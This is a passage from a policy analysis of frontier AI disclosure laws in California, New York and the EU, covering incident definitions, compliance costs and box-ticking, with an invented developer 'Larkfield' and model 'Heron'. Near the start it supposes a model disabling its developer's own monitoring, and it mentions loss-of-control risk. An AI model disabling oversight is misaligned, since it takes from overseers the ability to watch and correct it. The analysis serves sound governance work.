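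The proposal would close the gap that the July incident exposed, but its definition of a serious incident is narrow. OpenAI defined one as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition. The definition might not cover a model that disabled its developer's own monitoring, because no third party would be involved, or one that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

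OpenAI may also have a commercial interest in the change. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty to monitor models in training would impose similar costs and delays on competitors that do not yet have such safeguards. That interest would be a reason to examine the proposal's details, such as which developers it covers, but the reporting gap exists regardless of who benefits from closing it.

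### Whether two documents are better than one

There is a good argument for writing the legal text separately from the operating policy. The legal text has to cover SB 53's ten topics and the EU's categories, and identify who is responsible. For OpenAI, one company is responsible for compliance in California and another, in Ireland, for compliance in the EU. The operating policy has to change quickly when a model does something unexpected. Keeping it separate also avoids the pressure to use vague wording that comes with legal force, and may let a company openly hold itself to more than the law requires.

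OpenAI's compliance document is also broader than its operating policy in one respect, because it treats loss of control and manipulation as separate categories. The Midas Project could complain about a missing tier for loss of control only because OpenAI's legal framework contained one. OpenAI has committed to keeping that framework up to date with its policies and procedures, which should limit how far the two can diverge.

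Even so, OpenAI's public account of its decisions suggests that its legal compliance framework and its working policies have already diverged. OpenAI cites the Preparedness Framework, not the legal one, as the reason that Astra needed safeguards even for internal use, and it paused work that did not comply with those safeguards. A third document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, explains OpenAI's practices for containing, testing and monitoring models. People also make decisions that no framework dictates. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony that the board's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested delays to models. The group notes that outsiders know little about when or why. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions this committee only as a recipient of material updates to the document.

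OpenAI has not publicly described a decision that depended on a tier, although the tiers are part of the text that California can enforce. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff ignore the legal framework, since they may assign a tier to every model and keep the tiers private.

Gallagher sees the same problem at Anthropic. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She wants an independent body to write the standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. She reports that Dean Ball considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because policymakers can't define the best standards while the technology changes so fast. An expert body outside government could address some of his concern. Gallagher also predicts that the rules companies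 write for themselves will converge on the weakest ones, but the evidence for this is thinner, since OpenAI's legal framework is vaguer about safeguards than its operating policy but more complete about risks.

A smaller remedy would be a table in each system card showing the model's legal tier beside its rating under the operating policy. The entry for Astra's cyber abilities would presumably be "Critical; Tier 3" and be quick to write. For loss of control, OpenAI would have to make a judgement that its operating policy doesn't require, using methods that are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology, in comments on OpenAI's policy blueprint for governing frontier AI, lists metrics for loss of control among the tools that don't yet exist. OpenAI could still publish a provisional tier with its reasons, since it already warns in its framework that most of these tiers are exploratory.

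## Does reusing existing templates make frontier transparency cheaper?

OpenAI's single legal framework for California and the EU presumably saves it some work. The claim that templates make frontier transparency cheaper extends this reasoning to other developers and other kinds of disclosure. It depends on four premises:

1. The older and newer duties overlap.
2. The overlapping parts account for a real share of the cost.
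3. Companies and lawmakers reuse them in practice.
4. The saving pays for more disclosure, or better disclosure.

The overlap is uneven. A 2019-style model card supplies most of the descriptive information in an SB 53 model report but hardly any of the risk information. The other premises are harder to judge, because legislators spend time writing and passing a law, developers spend money complying with it, and the state pays to enforce it. A template may save time or money for one of these groups without helping the others.

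### Writing the law

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" in exactly the same 37 words that AB 2013 uses to define "artificial intelligence", as a comparison of AGORA's text with Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* confirms. AB 2013 had started out with different wording, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), a staff analysis of another bill:

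| Part of the definition | AB 2013, April 2024 draft | AB 2013 as enacted | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system or service" | "an engineered or machine-based system" | Identical to AB 2013 |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | "varies in its level of autonomy" | Identical |
| Aims | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Identical |
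| Activity | "generate content and make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" | Identical |
| Effect | "influencing a real or virtual environment" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Identical |

AB 2885 was meant to give California a single definition of AI. Its author adapted the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The words "engineered or" seem to come from a federal standards agency and might one day extend the definition to AI that runs on living tissue. Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *California Seeks to Have Consistent Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

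Committee staff exaggerated when they warned that 63 bills could bring 63 competing definitions into state law. Their own list of related bills has only 12 that define the term and 25 that use it without defining it. The shared wording also appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, part of a law on generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and in the California Legislature's *AB 316*, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously.

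Reusing AB 2885's definition of AI probably saved little work on SB 53. Nobody had registered support for or opposition to AB 2885 when the committee considered it, so the definition was not hard to agree on. The hard bargaining over SB 53 concerned other provisions. A September 2025 floor analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, lists 13 recent amendments on matters such as audits, penalties and the revenue threshold, and none specifically concerns the definition of AI. The definition also does little to determine whom SB 53 covers, because any modern chatbot fits it. Coverage depends mostly on the threshold of 10^26 operations, and AB 2013 has no comparable threshold.

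Lawmakers did not reuse a more useful definition from AB 2013, which defines a "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 requires a new model report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves the developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides what qualifies. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, fine-tunes the model and makes it much better at programming. AB 2013 would require a new training-data summary, but whether SB 53 required a new model report would depend largely on Larkfield's own criteria.

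AB 2013 also contained little legal detail that SB 53 could reuse. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law has no compliance mechanism and no provisions on trade secrets. SB 53 needed its own rules on redactions, incident reports and penalties. An August 2025 analysis reproduced by CalMatters traces SB 53 to the California working group's recommendations, modified parts of the vetoed SB 1047 and input from other stakeholders. The drafters therefore reused earlier work, but took more of it from SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, than from consumer law.

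### Published cost figures

California's fiscal analyses cover the state's costs but not developers' costs, which two outside organisations have estimated for other laws. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) covers general-purpose models in Europe. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critic at the American Enterprise Institute estimated the cost of the RAISE Act by asking leading language models to read it.

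| Who pays | Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | State Justice Department, August 2025 | Eight staff and outside consultants to run and enforce an earlier version of SB 53 |
| California | Possibly low millions of dollars a year | Assembly Appropriations Committee, September 2025 | The Office of Emergency Services' work on incident reports and internal-use summaries |
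| California | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | Assembly Appropriations Committee, September 2025 | The Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions |
| California | $2.5 million in total | Government Operations Agency, 2025 | Planning a public computing cluster, which is in SB 53 but is not a disclosure duty |
| Developers | 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment per model | The Future Society, December 2023 | Compliance with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act |
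| Developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | AEI, using language models | One company's compliance with the RAISE Act |

The Future Society's estimate covers models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations, while SB 53 applies only to models above that range. The estimate is also based on a draft that was stricter than other versions under negotiation, and the organisation used it to argue for stronger rules. For a model that cost $100 million, the estimate would range from $70,000 to $1.34 million.

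AEI, on the other side of the debate, also gives a modest estimate, which it equates to roughly one full-time employee. At $500 an hour, a rate assumed for this calculation, the upper figure comes to about $1.4 million, or 0.3% of the revenue of the smallest company that the RAISE Act treats as large.

I wouldn't put much weight on either number.

AEI's companion piece, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", and language models can list a statute's tasks without having information about how a developer does them. Still, an advocate of stricter rules and an opponent of the RAISE Act both estimated costs that a large developer could easily afford.

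No developer appears to have published its own figure. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, according to an analysis reproduced by CalMatters. That suggests a low added cost, though Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that held its competitors to the same standard. Three business groups complained of "significant costs" and of a $1 million fine for a possible "paperwork error", but the quoted parts of their letter include no figure for the cost of compliance.

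### Where a developer's money goes

Suppose that Larkfield spends 100 units of cost on Heron's model report. These numbers are invented:

| | Describing the model | Testing | Legal and security review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| A template halves the cost of description | 5 | 60 | 30 | 95 |
| Reuse halves the cost of review as well | 5 | 60 | 15 | 80 |

A model card template saves Larkfield 5 units. Even if the template made description free, it could save no more than 10. The larger saving, 15 units, is in review, which a template for describing models does little to reduce. Larkfield's lawyers save time when two laws use the same definitions and accept the same text, so that one review covers both.

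Real figures also suggest that writing a description takes little staff time. The detailed cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes each, while METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took some 1,100 staff hours, assuming a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough, because the cards covered much simpler models and had no legal review, and SB 53 doesn't require a study like METR's. But the gap is so large that a frontier developer could spend many times longer on its description and the expense would still be minor.

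If testing makes up most of the cost, reusing templates saves only a small share of it. But much of the testing arguably isn't a cost of the law, since SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests and Anthropic was already testing its models before the law existed. If Larkfield would have done all its testing anyway, the law adds only 40 units of cost, and reusing templates saves 20 of them, or half.

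This reply is reasonable, but it changes only the percentage. Larkfield still saves 20 units, 15 of them from review. The reply is also weaker for a developer that had done little testing before the law, because a template can't supply test results that don't exist.

### How New York's rewrite affects costs

New York's changes to the RAISE Act made compliance cheaper in two ways. Lawmakers copied California's definitions and documents, which lets developers reuse the work they do for California. They also removed the yearly audit. Only the copying supports the case for templates, because removing the audit saves money by requiring less.

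Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the New York and California laws require identical safety frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also accepts a system card or model card that contains the required information. Davis Polk, another law firm, advises developers to reuse their California compliance procedures in New York. Larkfield could post one framework and one model report on its website for both states, and its lawyers would mainly have to check where the laws differ.

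Some of those differences add compliance costs that a developer can't avoid by reusing its California documents. Every two years, a large developer must file a statement with New York's new office that lists its business names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement may help officials find the right person in an emergency, but it doesn't describe what a model can do.

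If New York's office uses its rule-making power, the two states' documents may start to differ again, and developers would lose part of the saving. That might be worth it if the new requirements produced better evidence about risk.

### Who pays for enforcement

Legislative staff expected AB 2013 to cost California little or nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024) labels the bill "nonfiscal", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) lists "Fiscal: No". The state's Justice Department later asked for enforcement money, so the label was a poor guide to the real cost, perhaps because the bill named no enforcer.

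The department was more explicit about SB 53, saying in August 2025 that it could not absorb the work without new funding. It planned to put the eight new staff in its Consumer Protection Section, which suggests that the same lawyers could learn to handle both consumer and frontier cases. Lawmakers then moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. In the September analysis, the Justice Department's likely costs were much lower and the emergency office had a new expense, so the change seems to have moved much of the cost to that office.

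A shared team of specialists could save more. An analysis of *SB 69*, a California bill to create an AI programme in the Justice Department, estimated that the programme would cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million in the next. That is more than the department wanted for SB 53 alone, but the team could work on several AI laws.

The EU has had something similar since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office's enforcement powers began. According to an analysis by Joel Christoph, summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter before that date, the Office would be able to demand both training-data summaries and model reports, and to commission independent evaluations. An official who finds a vague account of data filtering in a public summary can ask the same company for the details. California has no equivalent, because AB 2013 names no agency and SB 53 divides its work among several.

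New York will charge much of the cost to large developers, who must pay a proportionate share of the new office's expenses. In California, most of SB 53's costs will fall on the state's General Fund, according to the state's analyses. Fees may make enforcement less vulnerable to budget cuts, but they don't make it cheaper.

### Conflicting definitions

Matching two state laws doesn't help much with EU compliance, because the EU has a lower computing threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could need a Model Report under the EU's code of practice but no report under SB 53. The EU also covers a wider set of risks.

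A company can deal with this by writing for the broadest definition first and reusing parts of that text elsewhere. Larkfield could condense its EU Model Report into the summaries that SB 53 requires, but it could not expand four sentences written for California into a detailed case that Heron's risks are acceptable.

Larkfield could also solve the problem of "substantial modification" by adopting AB 2013's definition in its safety framework. The same update would then trigger both a new training-data summary and a new model report, so staff would only have to decide once whether an update qualifies. But Larkfield might have to publish more model reports, which could cost more than the shared definition saves.

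SB 53 partly addresses future conflicts. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's main definitions, it must consider international standards and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

### Duplicate filings and one-filing rules

Public documents cause little duplication, because a framework on a company's website is available in every state. Duplication comes mostly from documents that go to officials. Larkfield must send summaries of internal-use risk to one office in California and another in New York, and must report critical safety incidents to both.

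The incident reports are at least easy to reuse. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. If Larkfield discovers an incident on the morning of 1 March, its New York report is due on 4 March and its California report on 16 March. It could send the same text to both offices by 4 March and amend the California report if it learned more. The business groups had objected that even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, so the burden is mainly having to report quickly.

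SB 53 also allows one report to satisfy two governments. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as a substitute for California's, provided that:

- the federal standard is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter;
- its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk;
- the developer tells the Office that it intends to use the federal rule.

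The developer then doesn't have to report separately to California, unless the federal rule requires it. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks SB 53, so California keeps its power to enforce. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the federal reports.

This design is sensible, but Davis Polk noted after the RAISE Act's final signing that no such federal standard existed. The provision also covers only incident reports and federal substitutes, so California's emergency office can't use it to accept a report written for New York. Extending it to other states would be a simple way to remove a duplicate filing.

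SB 53 does prevent duplication within California. According to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters, it overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Without this provision, Larkfield might have had to comply with rules from San Francisco and Los Angeles as well as the state's.

### Whether the saving buys better disclosure

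SB 53 doesn't require a developer to put its savings into better tests or fuller reports. Larkfield could use its 20 units to pay an outside evaluator, or it could keep the money. The published evidence doesn't show which choice companies tend to make. Anthropic's system cards are long and detailed, but they already were before SB 53 took effect, and other companies with access to the same templates disclose much less.

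Lower costs could help indirectly by making a law easier to pass, but they may come with weaker oversight. New York's lawmakers dropped the audit requirement in the same rewrite that aligned the two laws, which made the law cheaper for developers but left the public without an independent check.

Lawmakers could explicitly offer the savings in return for better disclosure. For example, a state could accept another jurisdiction's model report in place of its own only if the report included test methods, human baselines and margins of error. Larkfield would save on legal review, and readers would learn that Heron's score of 64% was too close to the 65% threshold to be reassuring.

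## Do existing templates turn frontier transparency into box-ticking?

Making a report cheaper to produce is of little use if nobody learns anything from it. Critics call empty reports box-ticking, but people also use the term for any paperwork they find tedious, so it needs a stricter definition. A disclosure is box-ticking about a given risk if readers are as likely to see it when the risk is high as when the risk is low. Such a disclosure can be true, complete and legally required without giving readers any new information about that risk.

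### Measuring what a reader learns

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron, the fictional model from Larkfield, could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. She then reads in Larkfield's model report that Heron supports 40 languages. Larkfield would have reported this whether or not Heron was dangerous, so her estimate should stay at 10%.

Now suppose Larkfield reports a high score on a test of laboratory knowledge, and that 80% of dangerous models get a high score but only 10% of safe ones do. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. Of these, 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones would score high, so the chance that a high scorer is dangerous is

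80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The size of the update depends on how likely the evidence is from a dangerous model relative to a safe one. That ratio is eight for a high score and one for the list of languages.

| What the reader sees | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field that Larkfield fills in the same way regardless | 100% | 100% | 10% |
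| "Heron is below our threshold", with no score | 80% | 95% | 9% |
| A high score on the laboratory test | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| A low score on the same test | 20% | 90% | 2% |

All these figures are invented. The "below our threshold" entry barely changes her view because Larkfield picks both the threshold and the test, so it could truthfully write the same sentence about most models that are dangerous. A low score is reassuring only if Larkfield would also have published a high one.

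Penalties also affect how informative a disclosure is. If a false statement could cost a developer $1 million, fewer developers of dangerous models will risk making it, so the same statement becomes better evidence of safety.

Whether a disclosure meets the definition depends on the question being asked. The list of languages is useless for judging weapons risk, but a customer in Brazil may need it.

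### The argument, and a warning about SB 53

Set out step by step, the case against templates runs as follows:

1. A template rewards a company for filling in every field, whatever the entry is worth.
2. Companies therefore fill in each field at the lowest level that officials will accept.
3. This takes effort or attention away from catastrophic risk.
4. The template borrowed from consumer law causes the problem.

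The conclusion needs all four steps. If companies write empty reports for some other reason, taking the template away won't improve them.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, mostly approves of SB 53 but warns that companies may produce data that "checks the box without improving understanding of real issues". Its example is the summary of internal-use risk that large developers send to the state every quarter, even when nothing has changed. It argues that unless officials analyse these filings and share what they learn, the result could be "bureaucratic sludge" that buries the real risks. It adds that such a failure could push legislators toward heavier regulation.

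The example is slightly overstated, because a developer can propose a different reasonable schedule. Repetitive filings can also still be useful. After twelve filings that report no change, one that reports a change would stand out, as long as the developer would admit to the change and an official was reading. SB 53 makes that admission more likely by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone to study the summaries.

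The quarterly summary also has no counterpart in AB 2013 or the chatbot laws, so whatever its flaws, California didn't take it from a consumer template. Reason Foundation's warning therefore supports the first three steps of the argument but not the fourth.

### What other industries did with their forms

Scholars of disclosure are more pessimistic about it than most legislators are. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosure generally fails, largely because it floods people with material they can't understand or use. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies for their 2007 book *Full Disclosure* and found that many were ineffective, or even counterproductive, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. In their account, disclosure works only if the information changes what readers do and the readers' new behaviour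 pushes companies in the direction lawmakers wanted.

Food labels don't help much when nobody checks them, even though they give exact quantities. Shen and colleagues recount that the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal food agencies gave up on random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

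Companies can also report too much. When a new US rule required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for leaving something out. A frontier developer could similarly warn that each of its models might pose every risk in the statute. Such a warning would be hard to call misleading, but readers couldn't use it to tell which models to worry about.

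### Restaurant grades

Both groups of disclosure scholars made an exception for restaurant hygiene grades, which are about as simple as a disclosure can be. An inspector grades the restaurant A, B or C, and the restaurant posts the letter by its door. Fung, Graham and Weil rated such grades one of only two "highly effective" policies in their study.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, tested that reputation on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, eight of the 8,941 graded restaurants had a B and none had a C. An A required 90 points out of 100, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, while two scored 89. Inspectors were evidently reluctant to give restaurants scores just below an A.

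Suppose that a tenth of San Diego's restaurants were dirty and that all eight Bs went to dirty ones. A diner who saw an A should then have lowered her estimate of the chance that the restaurant was dirty from 10% to 9.9%. The scores were reasonably consistent from one inspection to the next, so the county had useful information and lost it when it converted the scores to letters.

Louisville had a similar result after lowering its minimum score for an A, which was 93 until 2010, 90 from January 2011 and 85 from that September. Diners who saw more As that autumn could easily have concluded that the kitchens were cleaner. Frontier developers can also change their thresholds, and Zhu found that they often leave out the details when they describe such changes.

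In New York City, by contrast, grades varied a lot, but mostly by chance, and a good score in one year predicted little about cleanliness in the next. Violations on the city's scoring sheet could total 1,286 points, compared with 100 in San Diego, and Ho suspects the sheet was too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. After grading began in 2010, complaints about restaurants did not fall, and internet searches for "food poisoning" followed the same trend as in nearby areas without grades. These are rough measures of illness and could have missed a small benefit.

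The best evidence for grades came from Los Angeles, where Jin and Leslie concluded in 2003 that grade cards made restaurants cleaner and cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, expanded the data and found that the result did not hold up. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state just before grading started, so the following years looked good by comparison. Other Southern California counties improved just as much without changing their grading. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants across the region. That is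 possible, but the case for grading is weak when counties that didn't change their grading improved equally.

Daniel Ho led this work, co-wrote Shen and colleagues' paper on AI data, and was a senior adviser on the California Report. Agreement among these sources about the limits of disclosure is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources would be.

### New York City's hiring audits

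New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for frontier disclosure, because it concerns AI and lets companies decide whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers that rely on software to screen applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

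In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, since it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, considers itself exempt, or got a bad result and hid it.

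Hiding a bad result can also be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Voluntary schemes also leave readers unsure what a missing result means. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to take part in grading, only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online.

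Readers lose much of a test's information when developers publish only good results. Suppose half of all developers never run the laboratory test, and the rest publish low scores but withhold high ones. With the numbers from Heron's case, readers would then see no score for 90% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones. A model with no published score would have about a 15% chance of being dangerous, compared with 47% if a high score had been published.

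The audits that employers did publish were often poor. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them from 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some auditors had used a random-number generator to score imaginary applicants. This is box-ticking, because random scores can't show whether the real software is biased. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published failures.

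City officials caught little of this. The State Comptroller investigated and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The state auditors also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

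Even so, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the software altogether, although nobody was enforcing it. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since human recruiters also discriminate and don't have to publish an audit.

These cases and AB 2013, whose loose wording let OpenAI and Anthropic avoid naming a single dataset, are good evidence that many companies do the minimum. But companies don't always do so. Anthropic's system cards, for example, contain far more about dangerous capabilities than any American law requires.

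### Whether routine disclosures crowd out serious work

New York's restaurant grading system provides the clearest example of displacement. It was meant to expose dirty kitchens, but it seems to have shifted inspections toward fairly clean ones. Inspectors had to return to many restaurants just to settle their grades, and 58% of these visits went to places that had first scored in the B range. Compliance inspections, which Ho describes as generally going to worse restaurants, fell from 8–15% of all inspections to under 5%. The city also planned to hire 20 more inspectors and began returning sooner to restaurants that did poorly, so the number of visits to bad restaurants may have fallen less than their share of inspections did.

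Pollution reporting had a comparable result. Thousands of American industrial sites must report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. A company can lower its total by cutting whichever emissions are cheapest to reduce. An AI company could similarly raise its transparency score by publishing its water use while describing only vaguely how it tests whether its models could help someone build weapons.

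For frontier developers, the borrowed fields are probably too small to displace much testing. Heron's seven descriptive entries would fit on half a page, and the parts of Anthropic's September card that came from older practice on data and usage policy took up about three of its 210 pages. The company is unlikely to have run another virology experiment if it had not had to list its supported languages.

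Officials' attention is scarcer. If ten large developers each filed a quarterly summary, California's emergency office would receive 40 summaries a year, on top of incident reports. The state's lawyers might find it easier to pursue a missing contact address than to prove that a risk summary was misleading, much as New York's inspectors spent their time on borderline B grades. California has apparently not yet penalised anyone under SB 53, so this prediction is based on a different kind of regulator.

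### Pollution reports that changed behaviour

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after toxic gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. As The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains, the Inventory makes factories publish their toxic emissions every year but doesn't order them to cut those emissions. The hope is that public pressure will lead them to pollute less.

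Some investors and home buyers did react. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day the figures came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. When power plants and some other industries joined the Inventory in 1998, reported pollution jumped, and median house prices in the affected areas fell by 2–3%, according to *Toxic Assets*. The plants had presumably been polluting before, so buyers seem to have responded to the news.

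This is the kind of chain that Fung, Graham and Weil described, but Bui studied petroleum refineries and concluded that disclosure was at most one of several causes of the fall in reported emissions. Other pollution rules were tightening at the same time. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes how the apparent success still led regulators to create many information-based rules, on the theory that information was the third wave of environmental law.

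### Too much template, or too little?

The last step of the argument, that borrowed templates cause the problem, is the weakest. If it were right, the parts of a frontier report borrowed from consumer documents should be vaguer than the parts companies designed for themselves. SB 53 reports are closer to the reverse. The borrowed fields, such as release date and supported languages, get precise answers that have no bearing on catastrophic risk. The risk summaries and safety frameworks address the right subject, but companies can be as vague as they like in them.

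Irrelevant fields and vague answers are separate problems that need different fixes. An irrelevant field does little harm and can stay if somebody needs it. A vague answer about biological weapons does more harm, and consumer templates can't be to blame for it, because none of them covers that subject.

The timing also counts against the template as the cause, because companies were already using the term "meaningful uplift" in their voluntary frameworks, without defining it, before SB 53 existed. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about wording that OpenAI had written itself. An external rule with a fixed meaning would have left less to argue about.

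Every provider fills in the same EU training-data form, so comparing their answers is close to an experiment. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded the French developer Pleias A+ for transparency and Anthropic C. If the form itself made companies evasive, it should have affected both. The difference more likely comes from what each company stands to lose by being open.

A fixed template for test results might therefore reduce box-ticking. When Reed and colleagues graded three companies' system cards against the STREAM reporting standard, each card left out details that another included. A form with a field for the human experts' score would have made Google's omission obvious. It would also have stopped Larkfield from writing only that Heron "did not reach the threshold", which is consistent with a score of either 20% or 64%.

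New York's hiring audits are the best objection to this proposal, because they went wrong despite having a standard formula. An impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so by the law's definition it can't exceed one. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above one in 54% of the audits. The city hadn't standardised the numbers that went into the formula. Auditors disagreed about which groups to count, and the rules let them pool data from several employers, so a reader often couldn't tell whether an employer's audit included any of its own applicants.

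A template for reporting weapons tests would make the equivalent mistake if it required only a score. A developer could then choose an easy test, or leave the safeguards on so that the model refused to answer. STREAM already lists most of what the template would need to prevent this.

Developers should also have to disclose when they set their threshold and report every test they ran on that danger, including any they later abandoned. Louisville's moving cutoff and the employers' silence show why these rules are needed. In San Diego, scores clustered just above the pass mark, so regulators should collect the scores themselves and not just a pass or a fail. Ho wanted cities to combine a simple grade for diners with the full inspection data in machine-readable form, so that researchers and review websites could look for patterns and produce better summaries. Gerchick and colleagues likewise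 recommend a standard format, a central public archive and a ban on overwriting old audits. Some employers had erased old audits by posting each new one at the same web address.

A fixed form would still go out of date. Models improve, developers may train on the questions, and a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may give all of them top marks next year. The score would then no longer help tell them apart, and filling in that part of the form would be box-ticking even if nobody had cheated. Somebody would have to replace the tests regularly, and developers would need room to report dangers that the form's designers hadn't thought of. These are drawbacks of standardisation, but letting every company invent its own format would be worse.

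### What the better disclosures had in common

The older regimes differ in several ways that seem to matter:

| Regime | Does the entry change with the harm? | Does someone other than the company decide who must file? | Who checks the entry? | Can readers punish bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody | Yes, by buying something else |
| San Diego grades | Hardly | Yes | Inspectors award the grade | Yes, but there is almost no bad news |
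| New York restaurant grades | Yes, but largely by chance | Yes | Inspectors award the grade | Yes |
| New York hiring audits | Sometimes | No | The city, poorly | Only by not applying |
| Toxic releases | Yes | Yes | Factories report their own figures | Yes; investors and home buyers did |

The pollution reports did best, although factories measured their own emissions. They seem to have done better because they contain amounts that readers can compare across plants and years, factories can't easily exempt themselves, and some readers had money at stake. Independent checks would presumably have improved them further. Bommasani and colleagues drew that lesson from the energy industry, where companies' own simulations had predicted serious harm and outside assessment could have given policymakers sounder evidence. Five regimes are too few to prove any of this, and knowing the outcomes makes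 it easy to pick out a feature that seems decisive.

Judged by the same features, the AI documents look like this:

| Document | Would it read differently if catastrophic risk were high? | Can readers compare companies? | Who could act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 summary | Almost never | Barely; there is no set form | Copyright holders, if it were more specific |
| EU training-data summary | Almost never | Yes, in broad bands | Copyright holders and the AI Office |
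| 2019-style model card | Only if the developer adds tests of dangerous abilities | On ordinary performance | Firms choosing a model |
| Chatbot notice | No | There is nothing to compare | The user |
| SB 53 report, descriptive half | No | Yes | Customers |
| SB 53 report, risk half | As much as the developer allows | Poorly | The Attorney General, customers and journalists |
| System card | Often, in its test results | Partly; companies choose different tests | The same people |
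| Safety framework | Not for a particular model | Loosely | The Attorney General, if the company breaks it |
| OpenAI's legal framework | Not without a published tier for each model | Poorly | The Attorney General, if OpenAI breaks it |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Perhaps | Only officials can | California's emergency office |
| EU Model Report | Yes, if the developer is honest | Only the AI Office can | The AI Office, which can restrict the model |

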